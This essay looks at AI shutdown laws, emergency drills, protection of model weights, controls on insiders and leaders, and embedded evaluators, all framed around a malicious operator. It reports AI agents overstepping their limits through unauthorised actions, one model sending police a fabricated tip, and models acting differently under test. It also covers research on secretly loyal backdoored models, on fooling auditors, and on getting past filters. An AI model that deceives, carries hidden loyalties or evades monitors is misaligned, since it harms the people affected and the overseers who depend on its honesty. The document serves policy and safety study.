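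A president planning to seize power could do far more damage with a shutdown law. The president appoints and can dismiss the secretary of homeland security, who decides whether a covered incident has happened. Although the bill covers little intended harm, it is broad enough for a dishonest secretary to abuse. Only one of the four kinds of incident requires any deaths or damage, so the secretary could claim that a rival company's model had concealed an ability from its monitors, which the company would find hard to disprove quickly. If the shutdown order also disabled AI systems that newspapers, courts or the opposition relied on, the president's own system would face less resistance.

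Shutdowns ordered by honest mistake would also do harm. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses could lose their workflows overnight if a model became unavailable. Some of those businesses might be using the model to defend themselves, as Hugging Face did when it used an AI model to analyse the attack on its network.

#### Judges, legislators and shared control

Courts can stop an abusive order, but perhaps not in time. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 48 hours to petition against an order. If the company used all of that time, the secretary could keep the order in place for a week before the company got an answer. The company could go to the appeals court during that week, and the bill doesn't prevent the judges from suspending the order, but they might hesitate to overrule the secretary when the evidence is secret. Requiring the government to get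 a judge's approval first would prevent more abuse, but it would also give a malicious operator more time.

A compromise would let an order take effect at once but lapse after, say, three days unless a judge confirmed it. Neither the text before the US Congress nor Sobel's amendment sets such a limit. Sobel's amendment would, however, let the High Court cancel or change officials' enforcement measures and award compensation, which might make officials more careful.

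Reports to the legislature expose abuse after it happens. The British amendment requires a report within seven days, followed by a debate in both houses as soon as practicable. The American bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline, and under it freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the non-public information that companies submit. A report would do little to deter a president who expected to control Congress soon.

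Shared authority offers protection before an order takes effect. Suppose each of three officials has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive order and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of failing to approve a necessary one. If a single official decides, each kind of error happens 10 per cent of the time. If an order needs approval from any two of the three, and they decide independently, each happens only about 2.8 per cent of the time. Getting a second approval takes a little longer, but deputies could be on call at all hours to limit the delay.

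The calculation fails if one person can dismiss all three. The American bill has this problem because the secretary, the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence all work for the president. The secretary also has to consult the other two but doesn't need their consent. A judge, a member of the opposition and an official with a fixed term would be more independent, although letting legislators or judges make executive decisions could raise constitutional objections.

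If the police and the army obey only the head of state, no law can force him to shut down his own system, whichever officials it authorizes to order a shutdown. Such a law might still help staff who wanted to refuse his orders. A data-centre manager with a valid court order could cut off the system and claim to be following the law. But if only his own cabinet could issue valid orders, the staff's habit of obeying the law would help him keep the system running.

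This makes the dispute over state and federal law relevant to coups. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter AI standards than the federal ones, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's revision would keep state laws with stronger protections for people. If California or New York later gave its courts the power to order a shutdown, a president could not remove that power by dismissing a cabinet secretary. He could still ignore the courts or send troops to guard the data centre, but that would make his intentions much harder to hide.

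## Why preparation can grow more slowly than capability

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill was still in committee 126 days later, on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Even if it had become law that day, the 90 days allowed for writing its rules would have ended 216 days after the announcement.

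If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 3.4-fold in 216 days. If a system could complete 12-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, its successor after 216 days could complete 41-hour tasks, about a week's work, at the same rate. If the doubling time were five months, task length would grow about 2.7-fold. If the bill passed only at the end of the session on 3 January 2027, the wait would be 254 days, and task length would grow about 4.2-fold with a four-month doubling time.

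Task length is only a rough proxy for danger. The estimates come mainly from software tasks, and a system that can do a week of programming is not necessarily three times as dangerous as one that can do two days. A small improvement can also raise the danger suddenly. A system that always stalls at step 11 of a 32-step attack may do little damage, but a slightly better one might complete it. The harm also depends on what the operator wants, what the system can access and how well the victims defend themselves.

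Voluntary guidance can take even longer than a bill. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) add AI to existing guidance on incident response. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a workshop followed in May 2026 and ten voluntary practices in October 2026. The process took about 15 months, long enough for task length to grow about 13-fold at the same rate.

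### Ambiguous warnings

Governments rarely have clear evidence of a new danger before it causes harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin explains, policymakers can act quickly on limited evidence and risk holding back innovation, or wait for better evidence and risk intervening too late.

In RAND's 2025 study of emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checks by independent evaluators. Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use, so a reassuring test result may be weak evidence that they are safe.

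Even real disruption can be hard to interpret. In November 2026, outages grounded flights across the United States and affected banks and Microsoft services. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026), Rob Karas of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said his team compared a week of network outages with the previous 52 weeks and found only a slight increase. Such a comparison can prevent needless panic, but it could miss an outage that a hostile operator caused to test his system, because one outage would hardly change the total.

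### What developers know and governments don't

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by their agents between July and October 2026. The figure comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, who thinks the true number is probably over 80. About half the incidents affected an outside party.

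The developers were sometimes slow to discover incidents involving their own models. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A government that relies on developers' reports will learn of such incidents even later.

Governments may also struggle to understand what they find. Karas's team asked an AI system to take apart a web application, and it found a way to run its own commands on the target computer. Three testers with 60 years of combined experience could not work out how it had done so.

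Employees could tell the government what their company knows. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which staff think their company's new system threatens national security but don't know whom to contact. It recommends regular government interviews with employees, a hotline staffed by experts, and auditors based inside AI companies, modelled on the nuclear industry's resident inspectors.

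Legal protection would make it easier for employees to speak up. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025, but 18 months later the committee had not held a session to amend and vote on it, Broadband Breakfast reports. The delay matters especially if the head of the company is malicious, because employees may be the only people who can report him in time.

### The cost of stopping first

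Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer has a system that speeds up AI research tenfold. The developer isn't sure that its safeguards are sufficient, but uses the system anyway because it fears that a less cautious competitor will build something similar and overtake it.

A company that pauses falls further behind when its competitors are improving faster. If a rival's software doubles in efficiency every four months, it improves by about 8 per cent during a two-week pause. If it doubles every eleven days, as Davidson and Houlden's median estimate implies once AI fully automates the research, it improves by about 140 per cent in the same period. Companies would therefore have the strongest reason not to pause when self-improvement was fastest.

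Governments also worry about falling behind. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others. RAND publishes findings from them in its *Infinite Potential* series. In one scenario, Two Moonshots, participants learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Later, an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

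*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of this scenario. Participants who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

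Participants also had to judge whether the company's technical claims were true. A malicious head of an AI company could exploit both problems by exaggerating China's progress, presenting his own system as the only answer and asking for exemptions from oversight. Officials might lack the expertise to contradict him.

### Split authority

According to Colgan and colleagues, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut the electricity to an escaped AI system both quickly and legally. They say current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. A shutdown law might therefore settle an argument between departments over who decides without making a shutdown much faster.

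Official guidance also has gaps. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) took 15 months. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and it covers significant "uninstructed" actions that break the operator's rules.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* classifies behaviour produced by a planted backdoor as instructed. Under this definition, an attack the operator ordered is therefore not a control incident, and neither, presumably, is an action that results from a secret loyalty.

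MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guidance on incident response and is considering a second part on misuse and malfunctions. Splitting the guidance makes each part easier to write, but staff who receive an alarm may not know whether the system is malfunctioning or obeying a malicious operator, so they need instructions that work in either case.

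### Dependence on AI

The more an organisation relies on an AI system, the more it loses by switching the system off. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter said they used AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

By the test given earlier, a shutdown that costs $50 million and could prevent a loss of $5 billion breaks even at a 1 per cent chance of danger. If businesses come to depend on the system and the cost rises to $500 million, the break-even chance rises to 10 per cent. Officials would then need much better evidence, and collecting it takes time.

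Jackson also discusses the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" is that serious accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because failures interact in unforeseen ways. If AI agents run several such systems at once, officials may be unable to predict what will stop working when they switch the agents off. An operator who wanted protection from a shutdown could encourage dependence on his system, for instance by offering it cheaply to hospitals and utilities.

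### What exercises found

Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have worked extensively on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do once it happens. Exercises provide some of the missing evidence, but only about how people respond to an invented crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, held over a two-month period beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 current or former American officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations, played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. Each exercise lasted two hours and required no preparation.

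The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur in other countries. The participants have to recommend a response before anyone knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

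The participants' recommendations depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI system acting alone, they wanted to work with China immediately to close off networks. The government could hardly prepare for war with China while asking for its help. A malicious operator could exploit this by planting evidence against a foreign government.

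Some responses made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But participants in every run thought the government had a poor ability to shut down the affected machines. They did not know which machines were most at risk, or how to coordinate a shutdown with the companies that had built them, some of which were abroad. They also wanted estimates of the harm that emergency measures would do to society. Participants in one run pointed out that the attackers would probably have compromised the communications needed to organise a response.

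Participants said the United States had not done the planning or built the capabilities that such a response would require. This is useful evidence that experienced people knew of no workable plan in 2025, but weaker evidence that a shutdown would fail, because the exercise tested no equipment and did not measure how long a shutdown would take. Two-thirds of the participants were analysts rather than officials, and the scenario assumed that the AI agents had already spread around the world.

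Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France came closer to the case of a malicious operator. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials took part in each country. They played cabinet ministers whose government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards appeared, and the ministers lost their influence over FlowGPT's developer.

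The officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis when they could have been responding. They could not reliably assess the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. These problems arose even though the developer was not the criminal. If it had been, its account would have been misleading as well as incomplete.

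Other exercises have dealt with narrower problems. In 2024, more than 50 experts joined CISA's first exercise with companies on AI incidents, a four-hour simulation of a cyberattack, according to SecurityWeek. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a RAND exercise on biological risks asked for better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread.

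AI companies also rehearse disasters, as Curi (2026) reported for Axios in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. According to Raw Story's summary of that report, *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn against them after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Such planning may protect the companies, but it would not necessarily help anyone stop the attack.

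### Why a growing lag is not inevitable

Institutions can react quickly after a shock. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, 29 days after tracing the attack to its own agents, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI in September, after further incidents.

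All of these pauses followed incidents and were voluntary, so the companies could also choose to resume. Anthropic's safety policy once promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this promise, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is direct evidence that competition can weaken a commitment to stop. Anthropic still paused some work that summer without the promise, but a malicious operator would not want to pause at all.

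The 216-day comparison may also make the prospects look worse than they are, because capability grows fairly steadily while preparation can improve in large steps. If the available window *W* halves every four months, and a new law with good equipment cuts the response time *R* from 60 days to 6 hours, that 240-fold improvement would offset nearly eight halvings of *W*, or more than two and a half years of progress. The law would help only if it came before the disaster and still suited the systems in use by then. After that, cutting *R* much further might be hard without letting machines make some of the decisions.

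Slower AI progress would give institutions more time. If task length doubled every year, it would grow only about 1.5-fold during the 216 days. Officials could learn from minor incidents and revise their plans before much more capable systems arrived.

AI can also help with preparation. Victoria Pillitteri, a manager at NIST, said the government already uses AI extensively to model and simulate emergencies such as the loss of the electrical grid. This speeds up planning, but it is less likely to speed up a vote in Congress or an agreement between departments.

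Jackson thinks preparation could also be a competitive advantage. A company or country that suffers fewer AI accidents keeps more of the benefits, so it might eventually overtake a rival that developed the technology first. If companies believed this, competition would encourage preparation. But the advantage builds up over years, while a company may lose customers to a rival within months.

### How to tell whether preparedness is improving

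A new plan or agency doesn't prove that a shutdown has become faster. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to find weaknesses that checklists miss. For AI, such exercises could measure each part of a response.

| What to measure | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | Have a test agent misbehave harmlessly without warning the staff who monitor it |
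| Time to decide | Call the responsible officials without notice on a holiday and give them incomplete evidence |
| Time to a verified stop | Order a group of agents to stop, and have outsiders check whether any of them can still act |
| Cost of a stop | Run part of a hospital or utility without its AI systems for a day |
| Independent knowledge | Ask officials what a developer's most capable system can do, and have outside experts check the answer |

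Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a version of the third test, which it calls a stand-down drill. The organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access its systems and have stopped acting. It has to test agents in teams as well as individually, because together they may do things that none would do alone. An agent's report that it has stopped isn't enough if its software tools still work.

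Such drills can show which improvement would help most. *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* (Jackson, Faith and Willis, 2010) adapts methods that engineers use to estimate how often a machine will fail. If each of the five steps of a shutdown works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole response works about 59 per cent of the time. Raising one step to 99 per cent improves this only to about 65 per cent, so an expensive new switch may achieve little if the other steps don't improve.

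Even 20 successful drills in a row don't prove that a response is reliable, because one that failed 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The systems also change, so organisations would have to repeat the drills with their newest models. If they can stop last year's model in ten minutes but need an hour for this year's, they have become less prepared, however much they have spent on preparation.

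In most drills, the person in charge wants the system to stop. To prepare for a malicious operator, an outside body would have to run drills in which the chief executive refuses to cooperate, gives false information and tells staff to ignore the shutdown order. The staff would know it was a drill, so how they responded would be weak evidence of what they would do in a real emergency. But the drill would show whether anyone else had the passwords, the keys to the building and the legal authority to use them.

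## Keeping powerful systems out of malicious hands

If a malicious operator never gets a powerful system, nobody has to shut it down to stop him. The measures needed to prevent this depend on the operator. A locked server room stops a thief, but not a chief executive who can order someone to open it or a customer who rents the model. For open-weight models, the main preventive measure is deciding not to release a dangerous one.

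### Securing the weights against thieves

For its 2024 study on protecting model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal the weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
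|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
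| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The hardware limits in SL4 rely on the size of a leading model's weights, which fill terabytes, far more than the text of any one answer. If the hardware let out only one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

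RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Most of its analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign country is secretly stealing the weights. A company would have much more trouble protecting them from its own government, which matters if the malicious actor is a head of state.

Developers don't publicly state which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. If so, many were only beginning to protect their weights against their own employees, because SL2 does not cover insiders.

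Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 once AI can automate AI research. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind less careful rivals.

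In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its model weights, but cannot promise how effective its protections will be against future attackers. It has built prototypes of isolated working environments, although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its roadmap sets a deadline of July 2027 for completing most of a long list of security improvements. If research automation arrives that early, a thief might have several months to steal such a system before the improvements are finished.

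These measures protect only weights that a developer keeps private. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a post in the multipliercg newsletter, most known frontier Chinese models are open-weight. The post also reports that the SL5 Task Force is trying to make SL5 a standard that companies can adopt.

A thief also wants the developer's research methods, which are harder to secure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would protect these methods mainly through compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know the whole of an important idea. At the highest levels of security, a company might also restrict its researchers' travel and communication. These measures make spying harder, but compartmentalisation can also hide a plot from honest staff. An engineer who sees only one part of a training run is less likely to notice that the chief executive has tampered with another part.

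### Controls on insiders and leaders

Approval by several people, which RAND recommends from SL3 upwards, is also the simplest control on a malicious leader. Its strength depends on who chooses the approvers. Suppose ten employees can approve access to the weights, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing to a malicious request. An executive who needs one approval and can ask all ten will get it about 65 per cent of the time. If he needs two, he will succeed about 26 per cent of the time. If a computer picks the two approvers at random and he cannot ask anyone else, his chance falls to 1 per cent.

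At SL4, RAND adds hardware protection for the logs, so that administrator access alone is not enough to rewrite them. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Such records would help against a malicious chief executive only if someone he cannot dismiss also reads them.

Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. This could expose an insider who secretly replaced an approved model with an altered one, but it could not detect a loyalty that was already in the approved model.

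Forethought wants these controls to work against senior executives as well as ordinary staff. In its policy, Anthropic also recommends to the industry that, once AI can automate AI research, controls should restrict everyone's ability to get around a company's rules on internal use, "up to and including the company's CEO".

Forethought also recommends rules requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Systems that do AI research should also refuse to insert secret loyalties or bypass security. AI workers following these rules would refuse an executive's order to make the next model loyal to him. He could get around this by using a version of the model without the rules, so the company also has to control who can use such versions.

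Governments can make a coup harder by buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no one person directs enough of it to seize power. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. But the leader could not abolish government oversight single-handedly, and removing the other protections might alert people. A leader who never sees an easy opportunity may also never form a plan, just as the fictional Dr Reeves had no plan until his AI adviser suggested one.

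### Testing for hidden loyalties

If someone inserts a secret loyalty, auditors have to find it. To test how well auditors might do this, Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, to serve one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

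The training used about 60,000 artificial conversations, some of which taught the model when to hide its loyalty. In new conversations with users who held certain views, the models showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time. They showed it at most about 2.5 per cent of the time when the user lacked those views, and 1 per cent when a different politician would benefit.

Lamerton and Roger then audited these and several similar models from the outside. For instance, they asked directly about hidden loyalties or wrote the start of a confession for the model to complete. In more than 3,000 attempts, they found nothing unless they used the politician's identity, even when they used their knowledge of what triggered the loyalty. Once they named the politician, the best combination of method and model succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts.

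An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the trigger brought out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers 70 per cent of the time without any loyalty training. An auditor therefore needs a version without that training for comparison, which may not exist if the developer has trained loyalties into every version.

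Auditors of an AI company would have a short list of suspects, because few people could order a secret loyalty built into its models. Guessing what triggers the loyalty is harder. Testing a model for loyalty to each of 10 executives, with 100 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations and would probably still fail if the real trigger was not among the 100.

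Examining the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of danger.

| Share of harmful examples in the data | Conversations with the highest danger rating | Of these, actually harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 per cent | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25 per cent | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125 per cent | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are tiny, and a sample with 3.125 per cent harmful examples would contain only about three of them. Still, one correct warning could start an investigation. The method requires access to the real training data, which a malicious executive could destroy or replace. Lamerton and Roger also cite research suggesting that an attacker could disguise the data well enough to pass inspection.

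Auditors may do better by examining a model's internal activity. Lamerton and Roger summarise an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to find those objectives. Tools that analyse internal activity could recover them, but direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple detectors based on internal activity could recognise models with planted backdoors, though nobody knows whether they would work on a model trained to evade them.

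These experiments suggest that auditors need the weights and training data, because they learn little from conversation alone. The experiments don't show how easily auditors could find a broad loyalty in a much larger model. Such a loyalty would affect more of the model's behaviour, giving auditors more chances to notice it, but a more capable model might hide it better.

### Staged access for customers

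Developers of hosted models can give dangerous abilities to trusted customers first. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but restricted its cyber abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

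Withholding the whole model is safer because customers have no chance to trick it, but doing so denies people its harmless uses. OpenAI's approach preserves those uses but depends on refusals and filters that a determined customer may get around.

Anthropic built an automated system to look for ways past its own filters that block help with biological weapons, and compared the results with those of people competing for cash rewards. In all 24 comparisons, the system matched or beat the best human entry, and took one to two days instead of weeks or months. This helps Anthropic find weaknesses before its customers do, but it also suggests that a malicious customer with a similar system could search for them just as quickly.

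Identity checks help a developer decide whom to trust with fewer restrictions. Claude had no good way to check GTG-1002's claim that it was testing defences, but a developer could have asked for proof. A state-sponsored group might then set up a genuine security company or recruit someone at an approved one, but both take time and leave records for investigators.

A group can also spread its work across many accounts so that none looks suspicious on its own. Anthropic aims to automate investigations of such activity by January 2027, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Faster investigations could stop a campaign like GTG-1002's before it reaches as many victims.

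Staged access protects only temporarily, because open-weight models with similar abilities will probably follow within months. Restrictions on cyberattacks also do little to stop a customer from using a hosted model to improve another model.

### Safeguards on automated AI research

Clymer and colleagues address self-improvement directly. After a two-day workshop with 20 experts, they proposed four safeguards and two thresholds by which developers should have them in place. A company crosses the first threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its software research more than laying off half its researchers and engineers. By then, it should:

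- understand in detail how its AI systems are trained, tested and kept safe, even if AI does most of the work;
- be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

Agents cross the second threshold, described earlier, when they can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little compute or human help. By then, the company should also:

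- quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks from systems it uses only internally;
- protect its software against theft by insiders, well-resourced attackers and the AI systems themselves.

Monitoring compute would slow a secret project even without exposing it. Suppose the monitors would notice anyone who diverted more than 1 per cent of a laboratory's chips. Under the growth model used earlier (with λ at 0.6), an employee who stayed below that limit could improve a copy of the laboratory's system at only about a sixteenth of the laboratory's pace, unless he could also copy its new discoveries.

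All four safeguards depend on the company wanting them to work. They could catch a rogue employee or a misbehaving AI agent, but a malicious chief executive could order staff to ignore the monitors and tell the government nothing. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that governments could continuously test the models that companies use internally, which may be more useful against such an executive.

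Anthropic's threshold for automated research may come later. The company would cross it when its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or when automation appeared to have doubled the rate of AI progress. A company that waits until then to tighten its controls might already depend on AI for most of its research. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so preparations begun when they published their recommendations in 2025 might not be finished until 2027 or later.

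Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* suggests limits that don't depend on predicting when a system will become dangerous. They cover the system's deployment context (where people use it), affordances (the tools and resources it can reach) and permissions (what it may do). A research agent might work only on an isolated group of machines, with a fixed number of chips and no internet access. It could design a large training run but would need a person's approval to start one.

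A company can impose such limits now, without knowing the system's goals. They are useful against accidents and could stop an employee from giving an agent too much freedom. But whoever runs the system normally sets the limits, so they would restrain a malicious operator only if someone else, such as the company that owns the data centre, enforced them.

### Independent evaluators inside AI companies

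In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR researchers such access in October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements that OpenAI signed in November with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

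| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Information from staff | Employees may share most things as they would with a colleague | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
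| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto it but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators do not get the same access as employees. The rule on information from staff could be especially important if the malicious actor runs the company. An employee might tell Apollo about a suspicious order, but Apollo could not publish the employee's account unless it found other evidence or the company confirmed it.

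Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. This is a sensible test for an AI with its own goals, but it may miss a model that is secretly loyal to the company's head unless the evaluators distinguish his intentions from the company's. Goodfire will examine the models' internal activity, which seems more promising for detecting hidden loyalties than only questioning the models.

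The teams are small even when they have good access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory and calls the arrangement a pilot. His company sells security services, so he has some interest in demanding more checks. But the investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his claim, because the three people who conducted it could not read all the transcripts from that one incident themselves.

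Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they assess. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR, a non-profit, is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access.

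Staff must also feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators.

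Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But the law requires banks to accept their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited theirs. A malicious chief executive could end the arrangement, although doing so suddenly would be a warning sign.

#### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 does not change this. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord encourages each company to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. It also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

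A board committee with its own auditor could learn things a chief executive would rather hide. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it doesn't specify who pays the evaluators, what they may see or whom they report to. It may make outside checks normal among companies that already accept them, but a malicious head of an AI company could sign it and then choose a lenient auditor.

### What restriction cannot do

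Whoever holds a model's weights can remove the rules and refusals trained into it. A thief, a user of an open-weight model, or a project head whom no one stops can retrain the model until it obeys. Customers of a hosted model cannot, so refusals work best against operators whom the host can already cut off. Protection against everyone else depends on who can access the weights.

However, restricting access to the weights gives more power to the people who still have it. Some of RAND's experts thought a company could not secure its weights without limiting access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this was unnecessary or unrealistic. Spies would find it harder to infiltrate such a small group, but a malicious leader could more easily fill it with loyal people.

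Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that spreading AI capabilities more widely could strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power. But once AI can rapidly improve itself to catastrophic levels, they advise caution until there is evidence that society can withstand the resulting attacks. Forethought would share the capabilities with several independent institutions, but how a company shares them matters.

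If five institutions each hold a copy of the weights, and each copy has an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 23 per cent. If the institutions instead use the model on the developer's machines, there are no extra copies to steal. But the developer can then cut off their access, perhaps just when they need the model to defend themselves against the developer.

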